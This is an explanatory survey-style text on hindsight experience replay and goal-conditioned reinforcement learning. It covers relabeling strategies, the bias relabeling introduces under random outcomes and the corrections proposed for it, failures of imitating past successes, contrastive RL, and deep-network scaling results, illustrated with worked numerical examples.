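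Finally, *Hindsight Experience Replay* tested the pick-and-place policy on a physical robot without further training there. The policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, because it had trained on exact positions and could not tolerate small errors in the camera's estimate of the box's position. After retraining in simulation with random errors of about 1 cm added to its observations, it succeeded in 5 of 5. The camera located the box only at the start of each trial. From then on the policy acted in a simulation, and the physical arm copied the simulated joint angles. These results show that the learned movements work on real hardware, but five trials are too few to show much about the range of goals the robot could reach.

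### Which goals to replay

The 2017 paper compares four strategies for choosing the additional goals. The table shows how each one applies to step 2 of the four-bit episode, in which the agent moved from 0100 to 0101.

| Strategy | Additional goals come from | Possible goals for step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Final | The last state of the episode | 0011 |
| Future | States later in the same episode | 0101, 0001 or 0011 |
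| Episode | Any state in the same episode | Any of the five states |
| Random | Any state from training so far | Any string visited in any episode |

The number k sets how many relabeled copies the trainer makes of each original transition. All the strategies except "random" solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly at every k tested. Only "future" came close to solving sliding, and it did best with k at 4 or 8. Performance fell when k was above 8, which Andrychowicz and colleagues attributed to the shrinking share of original data. At k = 8, only one transition in nine still has the desired goal.

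"Future" works well because it gives each transition a goal that the agent reached later in the episode. Under "episode", step 2 might receive the goal 0000, a state the agent had already left, so the transition would not be part of a recorded path to that goal.

If the set of goals is finite, the trainer could relabel every transition with all of them instead of choosing among them. Matthews and colleagues tried this with an ordinary goal-conditioned network and 512 goals, and training ran 264 times slower than with their own all-goals network. They regard HER as a good compromise between speed and performance, since a single well-chosen goal guarantees some positive signal, and call it the ubiquitous method for tasks with a yes-or-no reward at the end.

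### What relabeling does to the goals practised

Relabeling changes how often each goal appears in training. With the "future" strategy and k = 4, one stored goal in five comes from the designer. The other four are goals the agent happened to reach, so most of the training is on goals close to what the agent can already do.

The five-cell corridor illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose an untrained agent starts in cell 1, takes four random steps, and stays where it is if it walks into the left wall. It finishes in cells 1 to 3 seven times out of eight. If the designer draws desired goals evenly from cells 2 to 5, half of them lie in cells 4 and 5, but under the "final" strategy only an eighth of the relabeled goals do. As the agent improves, it finishes in cells 4 and 5 more often, so more of the relabeled goals lie there. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum,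 because the goals become harder without anyone arranging them by difficulty.

The curriculum depends on exploration moving the agent away from its starting state. Lyu and Sato (2024) point out in *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* that the chance of random exploration reaching a goal falls exponentially with the goal's distance from the starting state. When the desired goals are far away, the agent collects many relabeled successes near its starting point but only failures for the desired goals. Some later methods deliberately set goals at the edge of the agent's reach.

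Tasks with objects pose a further difficulty, because if the arm never touches the box, the achieved goal is the box's original position. Every relabeled transition then earns a reward of 0, and the data don't show how to move anything. This probably explains some of the failures in *Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026), which combines HER with learned options (multi-step sub-behaviours). Success reached 99% to 100% on a task where the arm only has to move its gripper to a target, but stayed below 12% on pushing and 13% on pick-and-place. The paper adds an extension for tasks with objects.

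Even with hindsight relabeling, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) could not train any pick-and-place policy until they recorded one state with the box already in the gripper and began half of the training episodes from it. They later found that they could drop this trick if some targets lay on the table and others in the air. The easier desired goals helped the agent learn to reach the harder ones, which relabeling alone had not done.

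HER complicates the question of whether an agent's competence matches its training goals, because the designer only partly determines those goals. They also depend on which states the agent happened to reach early in training, when its behaviour was mostly random.

### Refinements to relabeling

Several refinements keep the 2017 algorithm but change how it chooses goals. *Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment* (2021) replaces uniform sampling of future states with sampling that favours goals for which the network's value estimates are most wrong. Plain HER needed 2.9 times as many samples as this method on four simulated manipulation tasks.

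In *Next-Future*, Özgür, Zurbrügg and Kumar (2025) found that HER needed many more trials to learn when they tightened the tolerance that defines success. They attribute this to fewer transitions falling close enough to a relabeled goal to earn the better reward, which partly brings back the sparse-reward problem. They therefore made the first of the k additional goals the one achieved in the next state, which guarantees every transition at least one success. In the four-bit episode, step 2 would always be stored once with the goal 0101 and a reward of 0. This change improved sample efficiency on seven of eight simulated robot-arm tasks and the success rate on six.

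The additional goals need not come from the same episode. Lyu and Sato describe a mixture of original goals, future achieved goals, past desired goals, past achieved goals and the goal the agent is currently pursuing. In its most common form, only one goal in ten is an original. In environments where the agent can undo every move, they also add each stored step to the buffer in reverse, so a move from cell 2 to cell 3 of the corridor is also stored as a move from 3 to 2. Their agents learned faster and more reliably in mazes, especially symmetrical ones. Reversing steps relies on trips taking equally long in both directions, so it would mislead an agent that can fall off a ledge.

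Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *GCHR* that relabeling leaves information unused. An episode shows how to reach the goals visited along the way, and some of those actions could also help with the desired goal, even if no episode has reached it. They therefore pull the policy towards a blend of the actions it would take for those visited goals. Their analysis assumes that all states satisfying a given goal are about equally well placed to reach other goals. This is plausible when the states differ only in which way a robot is facing, but less so when a small difference in posture determines what the robot can do next.

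Other researchers have asked what a relabeled goal should mean. In many recent benchmarks, agents learn from fixed recordings and the goal is a complete state, so an agent that should place a cube must also match the recorded joint angles, gripper position and velocities. In *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026) observe that an agent that reaches a state also reaches every set of states containing it, such as "all states with the cube at this spot". Their method gives the network a reference state and a list of ones and zeros that marks which numbers in the state have to match. The list varies at random during training.

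Across five learning algorithms and several cube and drawer tasks, average success rose from 24.5% with complete-state goals to 55.0%. Agents that trained from the start on exactly the right variables reached 60.6%. In simple mazes, where the state contains little except position, the change made no difference on average. It sometimes lowered success for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, from 82% to 54% with one learning algorithm.

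A user can also change the list of success tests without retraining the network. The same network could place a cube, turn it to a given angle or move the gripper to a given point, although matching the cube's position and angle together remained difficult. The goal input can therefore express more kinds of goals, but each is still a condition on the recorded state. Vélez García and colleagues add that the network may not reliably learn conditions that are rare in the data.

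Relabeling has also failed on a task with several stages. Saxena, Goel and colleagues (2026) note in *VADAR* that most tests of HER involve reaching, pick-and-place or mazes, where any state makes a reasonable goal. They applied HER to a simulated kitchen task, starting from a policy already trained on demonstrations, and it barely changed the success rate. Two stronger versions did no better. One of them received a suitable goal state for each stage, so a lack of information about the stages cannot explain the result. However, HER was a baseline for their own method, and they report the comparison on only one task.

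### Goals written by a model

HER requires goals that a program can compute from the state. Researchers had begun to relax this requirement with image goals by 2019 and with language instructions by 2023. Some recent systems also drop the reward test or the off-policy learner.

*Act2Goal* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a robot a picture of the desired outcome as its goal. After training on human demonstrations, the robot practises by itself. The system relabels each short stretch of movement with the camera image taken at its end, then trains the policy to imitate that movement when given that image as the goal, without any reward. On difficult tasks outside the original training conditions, success rose from 30% to 90% within minutes. Because the robot practised in the new conditions before the final measurement, the 90% shows quick adaptation, and the 30% is the better guide to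 how far the original skill carried over.

When the goal is a sentence, relabeling a failed attempt requires working out which instruction it satisfied. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which processes video and text, to write an instruction that fits the attempt or report that the robot did nothing of note. The policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The baseline algorithm, GRPO, learns by comparing a group of attempts at the same instruction, so it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. After relabeling, the vision-language model scores the whole group on the new instruction.

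On simulated tasks whose instructions differed from those in the demonstrations, the method matched GRPO's final performance with about a fifth of the attempts. On a physical robot told to put a green container in a bowl, success rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO alone. The robot had tended to grab a roll of tape whatever the instruction. Relabeling turned those mistakes into correct examples of picking up tape, which seems to have taught the policy to connect words with objects. A control experiment supports this explanation: when Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions among groups of attempts, success on a microwave-closing task fell from 94% to 0%.

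They also ran into the off-policy requirement, because GRPO, unlike Q-learning, needs a correction when the policy acted under a different instruction. The exact correction multiplies one ratio of probabilities for every step so far. Over long episodes the product had a median of about 2 × 10⁻¹², so most of the data received almost no weight. Correcting each step separately introduces some bias but worked much better. The method still depends on varied failures, because a robot that makes the same mistake every time produces few new instructions to learn from.

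Hindsight relabeling also works for software agents. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) took failed runs by language-model agents on web and tool-use tasks and used one model to write, for each run, a request that the run did satisfy. A second model had to agree that the request fit before the run entered the training data. For instance, an agent that looked up seven suppliers and found none under the price limit has still done a sound price comparison. Training on relabeled failures together with the successes raised success on held-out tasks by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points over training on successes alone. Adding the same failures without relabeling them did much worse. *AgentHER* trains by imitation, so any detours in the failed runs remain in the training data.

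*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) extends relabeling to mathematics. When a language model reaches a wrong answer, the method treats its steps as a correct solution to a modified problem with that answer. Relabeling is harder to justify here than in robotics. A robot that pushes a box to the wrong place has still put it there, but a calculation with a false step may not be a valid solution to any problem. Relabeling is therefore safe only when the model chose the wrong calculation but carried it out correctly.

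## When relabeling misleads

When outcomes are partly random, hindsight relabeling leaves too many successes in the data for a goal. If an action reaches the goal by luck, the replay buffer records it as a success for that goal. If the same action leads somewhere else, relabeling replaces the goal with that other place in most copies of the attempt, so few copies remain as failures to reach the original goal.

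### A gamble that looks safe

Suppose an agent has two ways to reach a goal g. Action A reaches g in one step with probability 0.6 and otherwise traps the agent permanently. Action B starts a route that always reaches g in three steps. With the corridor's rewards (1 on arrival, discount factor 0.9), A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.9² = 0.81, so the agent should choose B.

Now let the agent try A 100 times while aiming for g, and let the trainer make four relabeled copies of each transition.

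| Outcome of A | Attempts | Original entries | Relabeled entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches g | 60 | 60 with goal g, reward 1 | 240 with goal g, reward 1 |
| Falls into the trap | 40 | 40 with goal g, reward 0 | 160 with goal "trap", reward 1 |

Since both outcomes end the episode, the estimate for A settles at the average reward over the entries with goal g, of which 300 out of 340 are successes. In general, with success probability p and k relabeled copies, the estimate is p(k + 1) / (1 + kp), which gives 0.6 · 5 / (1 + 4 · 0.6) = 0.88. The estimate for B is still 0.81 because B never fails, so relabeling doesn't change its proportion of successes. The agent therefore chooses A and fails 40% of the time. Two relabeled copies are enough to cause this mistake, and more data won't fix it because the proportions stay the same.

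In a more extreme case, from *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021), an environment has an extra action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. Relabeling treats this action as a good way to reach whichever state the agent lands in. Blier and Ollivier prove that HER overestimates the action's value in any finite environment, and in their experiments the agent learned to choose it every time.

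In an environment with 100 states that each serve equally often as the goal, an average of one in 100 uses of the action is aimed at a given goal g, and it succeeds 1% of the time. An average of one use also lands on g, whatever its aim, and adds four relabeled successes. The estimated success rate is therefore about 4.01 / 5 = 0.80, while the true rate is 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent would prefer this action to any route that is certain to reach g in four steps or more.

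The environment responds the same way whatever the goal, but the trainer chooses the new goal after seeing the outcome, so the entries for a given goal are no longer a fair sample of what the action does. Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022) argue in *USHER* that an earlier attempt to correct HER failed because its derivation assumed that the next state was independent of the relabeled goal.

In a deterministic environment, an action has only one possible outcome, so relabeling can't favor lucky outcomes. Blier and Ollivier prove that HER is unbiased in such environments, provided that every target state is reachable from every starting state. This helps explain why HER works so well on simulated robot arms. It also means that success on those tasks is weak evidence of how well HER would work where chance matters.

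### Corrections

Lanka and Wu (2018), in *ARCHER*, proposed one of the first corrections, but for a different bias. They argue that relabeling assumes the agent would have taken the same action if given the achieved goal, which is often false. Their method makes hindsight rewards larger than real ones, to pull the policy towards the relabeled actions. When the rewards are −1 and 0, this means shrinking the hindsight penalties. On two simulated tasks, in which a two-jointed arm either reaches for a target or flicks a spinner into position, the method learned faster than plain HER, and the opposite weighting slowed learning. In some experiments plain HER later caught up.

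ARCHER would not fix the trap example. If the trainer halves real rewards and doubles hindsight rewards, one of the settings Lanka and Wu tried, both estimates grow by a factor of 1.7, to 1.50 for A and 1.38 for B. The agent therefore still prefers A. The objection that motivated ARCHER is also weaker than the objection about luck, because off-policy learning can evaluate actions that the current policy would not choose.

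To correct for luck, USHER gives the value function two goal inputs, one for the goal the policy is pursuing and one for the goal that determines the reward, and relabels only the second. The network also learns to predict how likely each goal is to come up as a hindsight goal from a given state and action. The method uses these predictions to weight each update, giving less weight to outcomes that relabeling has made too common and more to those it has made too rare. In the trap example, the right weights are 0.68 for each of the 300 successes and 3.4 for each of the 40 failures, which brings the estimate for A back to 0.6.

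Schramm and colleagues tested USHER on several tasks with random outcomes:

- On a grid, a short path to the goal passed a square with a 75% chance of stopping the robot. HER took the short path, while USHER took the longer, safe one.
- In a driving task with a traffic light, HER learned to run the red light and USHER learned to wait.
- A simulated robot threw a ball at a target, with a 50% chance of wind. USHER succeeded 75% of the time and HER 55%.

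On three robot-arm tasks without randomness, USHER performed as well as HER, but it needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update. Schramm and colleagues limit how far the weights can depart from 1, which makes training less noisy but leaves some of the bias. Their proof requires the state to contain everything relevant to what happens next, although USHER still beat HER in the throwing task, where the wind was hidden.

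Blier and Ollivier's own solution avoids relabeling. It calculates the reward's contribution exactly by always including an update for the goal that the current state achieves. The estimates are unbiased but vary more than HER's, and for that reason a version of the method performed poorly when Schramm and colleagues tried it on a task with a freeze action.

Later work found other biases that appear even without randomness. Some algorithms speed up learning with multi-step targets, which add up the rewards from several recorded steps before using the network's own estimate. Those steps may include poor actions. In the corridor, an agent pursuing goal 4 might move from cell 2 to cell 3 and then back to cell 2. The two-step target for the first move is 0.9² × 0.9 = 0.729, although the move is worth 0.9.

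Wu and Chen (2023), in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish "shooting" bias, the error that builds up on the way to the goal, from "shifting" bias, the error that builds up once the agent is at the goal and has to stay there. They address shooting bias by training the value estimate towards the higher targets in the data, which tend to come from better actions, and shifting bias by cutting the multi-step sum short. The resulting method still learned well with ten-step targets and generally outperformed HER and earlier multi-step methods.

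Wu and Chen studied only deterministic environments, and their remedy for shooting bias depends on this. If outcomes are random, a high target may only reflect luck. In the trap example, the highest outcome of action A is 1, so favouring high targets would make the original problem worse.

### Imitating relabeled successes

Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), which Dibya Ghosh and colleagues proposed in 2019, does without value estimates. The agent acts, the trainer relabels each step with a state that the agent reached later in the episode, and a network learns to predict the recorded action. Formally, training maximizes the average of

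log π(a | s, g′)

over the relabeled steps, where g′ is the achieved goal. The agent then collects new experience with the improved policy and the cycle repeats.

GCSL is appealingly simple because it needs no reward function and no network learns from its own estimates, which removes the instability of bootstrapping. Training is ordinary supervised learning, which engineers know how to run at scale. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that GCSL improves a lower bound on goal-reaching performance. However, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* that there is little guarantee that the bound is close to the performance itself.

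Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, worked out what this kind of imitation does. With unlimited data and a perfect network, the new policy is

π_new(a | s, g) ∝ Q(s, a, g) · β(a | s)

where β(a | s) is how often the agent took action a in state s, averaged over all the goals it was pursuing. The update has two parts. It merges the policies for all goals into one, then shifts that merged policy towards actions that tend to reach g. The second part always helps, but the first can do more harm than the second repairs.

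Eysenbach and colleagues demonstrate this on a one-step problem with three actions and three goals. A smaller version has two levers and two prizes, X and Y. The left lever gives X with probability 0.7 and Y with probability 0.3. The right lever gives Y with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The agent starts with the best policy, pulling left for X and right for Y. Users ask for X and Y equally often.

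In the first round, the agent pulls each lever half the time. Of all its pulls, 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% are left pulls that give Y and 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% are right pulls that give Y. Imitating the pulls that gave Y means pulling right with probability 20/35 = 57%. The agent has unlearned part of a perfect policy, and each further round of fresh data makes it worse:

| Round | Right pulls when asked for Y | Chance of getting Y |
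|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 57% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 35% | 33.5% |
| 3 | 22% | 32.2% |
| Limit | 0% | 30.0% |

When the agent pulls the left lever to get X, it sometimes gets Y instead, and GCSL treats each such pull as an example of how to get Y. GCSL learns how often an action preceded Y, which mixes up how well the action works with how often the agent tried it. HER has trouble with the same levers because its buffer gains a success for Y when the agent pulls left for X and gets Y, but no failure for Y when the agent gets X.

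Eysenbach and colleagues correct for the agent's habit by training a second network to imitate all its actions without seeing the goal, then multiplying the old policy by the ratio of the two networks' predictions. In the lever problem, that ratio is 0.57/0.5 for the right lever and 0.43/0.5 for the left. These are in the proportion 4 to 3, which matches the levers' true chances of giving Y. The new policy still never pulls left for Y, because the old one gave that action zero probability.

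On the benchmark tasks from the GCSL paper, this correction produced a median gain of only 3%. When Eysenbach and colleagues made the data less balanced, the median gain was 149% with mostly deliberately poor actions and 62% with goals drawn from a narrower, skewed distribution. They suggest that the standard benchmarks may be accidentally easy. In a small navigation problem where one goal came up nine times as often as the other, plain imitation learned a near-optimal route only to the common goal. Whether GCSL fails therefore depends heavily on which goals the agent practises and how often.

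*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that, with a single goal, exact imitation of successes never makes a policy worse, though it may barely improve it. In one example, two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. An agent that chooses them equally often succeeds 50% of the time. After imitating its successes, it chooses the better action 50.5% of the time and succeeds 50.005% of the time, which closes 1% of the gap to the best policy. The relative gain in success rate equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the actions' success rates to their average, so imitation helps little when those rates differ only slightly.

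The theorem is consistent with the lever problem. The merged policy, which produced the data as a whole, gets Y 35% of the time, and the imitating policy gets it 35.7% of the time. Imitation therefore improved on the merged policy, but it did worse than the policy the agent already had for Y.

Russo also points out that successful episodes contain both good actions and lucky events, and an agent that copies them can reproduce only the actions. The problem gets worse when "success" means scoring above a high threshold. In his simulation with 100 actions, one reliably scored about 0.9, while the others averaged 0.5 but varied widely. Moderately high thresholds helped the agent find the reliable action, but very high ones favoured the volatile actions, and performance fell below its starting level.

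Two papers from 2025 narrow down when GCSL can be trusted. Štrupl and colleagues study a family of methods, including GCSL, in which the input also specifies the number of steps allowed. They prove that these methods reach optimal policies in deterministic environments and, under further conditions, nearly optimal ones in environments with little randomness. In other environments, a tiny change in the probabilities can make performance change abruptly. The proofs cover small, finite environments and exact calculation, so they don't account for neural network errors.

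*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* addresses a different weakness. An agent that imitates itself reinforces whatever habits it began with. The method therefore also evaluates every episode against the original goal. A learned similarity function estimates whether the agent finished near that goal, based on which states tend to occur close together in the agent's experience. If the agent finished far away, training lowers the estimated chance that its actions lead to the goal. This overcame poor starting habits and matched or beat leading methods based on GCSL and HER. Lei and colleagues instead keep Q-learning and use imitation only as a supplement.

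### Overconfidence that varies by goal

Because the errors from lucky outcomes don't affect all goals equally, an agent trained with HER can have accurate values for goals it reaches by dependable routes and inflated values for goals it can reach by a gamble. Its behaviour still changes with the goal in ways that look appropriate. In the trap example, the agent does try to reach g but overestimates its chances, so a test that only checks whether it heads for the right place would miss the error. Anyone who used the agent's values to choose its goals would also tend to pick goals that depend on luck.

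Schramm and colleagues trained a wheeled robot to drive around obstacles to a goal. One route was shorter but sometimes blocked. When it was blocked, the robot trained with HER kept driving into the obstacle, while the one trained with USHER hit it once and then went around. In simulation, HER reached the goal about half the time and USHER almost always. On the real robot, which replayed action sequences from the simulation, HER succeeded in 4 out of 10 trials and USHER in 6 out of 10, too few trials to establish the size of the difference. Both methods reached the goal every time when the short route was open.

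## Learning to reach goals without a reward function

Hindsight experience replay needs a test of whether a state satisfies a goal, such as "within 7 cm of the target" for a box on a table. Without some tolerance, the true value of every action would be zero for every goal, because in a continuous world with any randomness the chance of landing on exactly the right point is zero. When the goal is a camera image, the tolerance is hard to choose.

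Imitating relabeled episodes avoids the test but can undo good behaviour, as the lever problem showed. *C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020) kept a learned value estimate and dropped the reward function. It trained a network on recorded experience to tell, given a state and an action, whether another state came later in the same episode or was picked at random. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a simpler family of algorithms called contrastive reinforcement learning. The name comes from contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones.

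### Telling the future from a random state

The basic algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Draw a state s and the action a that the agent took there from the replay buffer.
2. Draw a delay of h steps with probability (1 − γ)γ^(h−1), and look up the state the agent had reached h steps later. This is the positive example. At γ = 0.99, the average delay is 100 steps.
3. Draw another state from a random point in the buffer. This is the negative example.
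4. Train a network, the critic f(s, a, g), to score the positive example high and the negative one low.
5. Train the policy to choose, for each goal g, the actions that the critic scores highest.

The critic has the two-stream design of some universal value function approximators, f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g). Its score f is converted into the probability that g came later, C = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)).

A few lines of algebra show what the best possible critic learns. Fix s, a and g. Let p⁺(g | s, a) be how often g turns up as a positive example after (s, a), and p(g) how often it turns up as a negative one. Training then maximizes

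p⁺(g | s, a) log C + p(g) log(1 − C)

The derivative with respect to C is zero when p⁺(g | s, a) / C = p(g) / (1 − C), which gives C / (1 − C) = p⁺(g | s, a) / p(g). Since f is the logarithm of the odds C / (1 − C),

f*(s, a, g) = log [ p⁺(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

The best critic's score is therefore the logarithm of the ratio between the goal's probability after (s, a) and its overall probability, p(g). The policy only compares actions for the same goal, so p(g) doesn't affect their ranking, and the highest-scoring action is the one that makes the goal most likely.

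Suppose cell 5 of the corridor makes up 10% of the states in the buffer, 30% of the future states recorded after a step right from cell 3, and 6% of those recorded after a step left. The optimal scores are log(0.3 / 0.1) = 1.10 for right and log(0.06 / 0.1) = −0.51 for left, so the agent steps right. If cell 5 were rarer in the buffer, both scores would rise by the same amount and the agent would still step right.

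The probability p⁺ is also a value function in the usual sense. Because of the way step 2 draws the delay,

p⁺(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^(h−1) Pr(the agent is at g after h steps)

where the sum runs over h = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is the discounted return of an agent that earns 1 − γ for every step it spends at g. So "reward-free" means that nobody has to write or compute a reward. The method still has an implicit one, which has the same form for every goal: get to g early and stay there. In a continuous space, p⁺ and p are probability densities, which can differ from zero at a single point, so the method needs no tolerance.

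### Relabeling as the whole algorithm

Step 2 is hindsight relabeling with the "future" strategy, but without Q-learning. The critic learns only by contrasting the relabeled pairs with random ones, without using the goal the agent was pursuing. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that their result can be read as showing that hindsight relabeling is itself a reinforcement learning algorithm.

The method also avoids the bias towards lucky outcomes. In the trap example, 60% of the futures recorded after the risky action A reach the goal and 40% end in the trap, so the failures still count against A. If the agent stays at the goal once it arrives, p⁺ is 0.6 for A and 0.81 for the safe action B, and the agent correctly chooses B. In the lever problem, prize Y follows 40% of right pulls and 30% of left pulls, so an agent whose goal is Y keeps pulling right.

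The critic's weakness is that it estimates the outcome of an action by averaging over all the goals the agent was pursuing. Suppose door A opens into a hall with ten exits, one of which is g. The agent is usually heading for one of the other nine, so it ends up at g only 10% of the time. Door B opens onto a slide that ends at g 20% of the time, whatever the agent does. An agent that went through A to reach g would succeed every time, but the critic scores B higher. To prove that each round of training improves the policy, Eysenbach and colleagues had to discard stretches of recorded experience that would have been much more or less likely if the agent had been aiming for the state it reached. In their experiments this filter could make performance worse, so they left it out.

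The full version of C-learning deals with averaging differently, by estimating how likely g is as a future state if the agent pursues g from the next step on. The recorded data may contain no example of this, so the network has to learn from its own estimate for the next state, as in Q-learning. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that this version finds the optimal policy when a table can hold all the states and actions.

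The C-learning analysis also gave a formula for a setting that engineers had tuned by trial and error. When Q-learning relabels goals with a mixture of next states and random states, about (1 + γ) / 2 of them should be random, or 95% at γ = 0.9. In a small test environment, the best share was very close to this prediction, but C-learning still predicted future states more accurately than Q-learning at its best setting.

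In the 2022 experiments, contrastive reinforcement learning was the only method to solve the hardest task with state inputs, where a simulated arm moves an object from one bin to another. Its success rate stayed below 50% on the harder camera-image tasks, which included pushing and the bin task, but none of the baselines made any progress on those two. On a maze task with a four-legged robot, where the goal was just a position, a method that directly modelled the probability of future positions did best. Success on the pushing task fell from 75% to around 35% when the researchers made the camera follow the robot's hand.

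### Deeper networks

Most reinforcement learning systems of this period used networks of two to five layers, while large language models had many more. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) asked whether contrastive reinforcement learning would benefit from depth. They deepened the policy and both halves of the critic together. To stabilize training, they used three standard techniques, including residual connections, which let a signal skip past a block of layers. They found that the full gains from depth required all three. The critic had to pick each state-action pair's real future out of a whole batch of candidates, which is harder than answering yes or no about a single candidate.

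The agents controlled a simulated robot arm, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid, and learned without rewards or demonstrations. Each network trained on 100 to 400 million steps of its own experience. The score is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near its goal.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Gain | Hours to train 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, bin picking (hard) | 38 | 219 | 5.7× | 30 |
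| Arm, pushing (easy) | 308 | 762 | 2.5× | 20 |
| Arm, pushing (hard) | 171 | 410 | 2.4× | 19 |
| Ant, U4 maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25× | 11 |
| Ant, U5 maze | 0.97 | 61 | 63× | 46 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3× | 12 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8× | 24 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 | 52× | 11 |
| Humanoid, U-maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50× | 47 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051× | 50 |

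Wang and colleagues report gains of 2–5 times in manipulation, more than 20 times in long mazes such as U4 and U5, and more than 50 times in humanoid tasks. The multiples are largest where the four-layer agent almost never reached its goal. After the thousandfold gain in the last row, the 64-layer humanoid spent only 59 of 1,000 steps at the goal, so it still mostly failed in the big maze. The result on open ground is more impressive, because the humanoid went from spending almost no time at the goal to spending about two thirds of the episode there.

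In the humanoid U-maze, performance kept improving with depth beyond 64 layers, up to 1,024 layers in the critic. The policy network went no deeper than 512 layers because training became unstable. In one series of runs on that maze, training took 17 hours at 64 layers and 134 hours at 1,024.

The deep agents beat all the baselines on eight of the ten tasks. In the other two, both humanoid mazes, soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm, used an ordinary shallow network, learned faster at first and ended at about the same level. On open ground the deep humanoid eventually did better than SAC, but it took over six hours to pass the level SAC reached in half an hour. Extra depth did little or nothing for SAC, with or without hindsight relabeling, so the gains depend on the contrastive objective as well as on the size of the network.

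### What the deeper agents did differently

Performance often jumped at a particular depth, such as 8 layers in the ant's big maze and 64 in the humanoid U-maze. Wang and colleagues found that the policies' movements changed with depth too. On open ground, a humanoid with 4 layers fell over or threw itself at the target, while one with 16 walked upright. In the U-maze, a 64-layer humanoid collapsed near the wall between it and the goal, while a 256-layer one learned to vault the wall, or to sit on top of it and wriggle across. According to Princeton's *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning*, going over the wall got the humanoid to the goal faster than walking around it. The jumps in performance may look more sudden than they were, because a humanoid that gets steadily better at walking scores close to zero until it can reach the goal.

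The critics also changed with depth. In the U4 maze, the ant must first move away from its goal to get around a wall. A 4-layer critic gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even behind the wall, while a 64-layer critic's values followed the path through the maze. Both were trained with the same kind of objective in the same maze, so the objective alone does not guarantee that the critic learns the layout.

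Deeper networks might do better because they collect better data or because they learn more from the same data. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues had one network collect experience while a deep and a shallow network learned from it without acting. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. Depth therefore helps in both ways, but a deep network can't make up for experience that covers too little of the environment.

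The results on fixed datasets only partly agree with this. When the critic and policy went from 4 layers to 64, performance fell sharply in two of three tests and rose slightly in the third. Poor coverage in the datasets may explain some of the drop, but the deep learner in the collector experiment did well on data it had not gathered itself. Wang and colleagues left the problem open.

### Later work on scaling

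Research in 2026 has confirmed that depth helps, but it has also found ways to get much of the gain with less computation. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) replaced the contrastive objective with a related one, in which the critic predicts at which step the agent will reach the goal, if at all. This critic also improved with depth, so the effect is not unique to the contrastive objective. With 32 layers, it clearly beat the 64-layer contrastive agents on 7 of 12 tasks.

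When the researchers made the largest ant maze four times bigger and retrained both systems on a billion steps, the contrastive agent's success rate fell below 30% while the new method's stayed above 80%. They attribute the difference to the contrastive loss, which pushes apart the embeddings of different states, even nearly identical ones.

The same study shows how much the choice of score matters. In an earlier form of the method, which rewarded only arrival, a humanoid controlled by a 32-layer network reached its goal every time but spent almost no time there, because it lunged at the target and fell. It learned to stay only when the training goal became a run of up to 32 consecutive steps.

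Contrastive critics can also fail to penalize falling. Suppose one action puts the robot at its goal on the next step, after which it falls and the episode ends, while another puts it at the goal and keeps it standing there. The critic gives both actions the same score because the goal is the only future state recorded after either one. With γ = 0.9, their true discounted times at the goal are 0.1 and 1. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) corrects this mainly by training a small extra network to predict how much of the discounted future the agent will survive, and adding the logarithm of that prediction to the score.

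The correction raised average time at the goal on all 12 tasks, which Li and colleagues had chosen or modified to make failure likely. For a humanoid on slippery ground, the average rose from 22 steps to 266. In their depth comparison, an 8-layer agent with the correction matched or beat a 64-layer agent without it on every task. Adding layers still helped the corrected agent on the hardest tasks, up to 256 layers in the humanoid U-maze.

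*Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026) gave the critic a sequence of three actions instead of one, since a sequence shows more about where a robot is heading than a single leg movement does. With the benchmark's default network, sequences of a fixed length raised the average time at the goal by 111% over 11 tasks. They also helped when training on fixed recordings, especially noisy ones, where extra depth had not helped.

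*ANCRe* (2026) changed the connections between layers and found that 16 layers could match or exceed the usual 64-layer design. Part of the gain that Wang and colleagues got from depth therefore seems to have come from compensating for an inefficient network and flaws in the objective.

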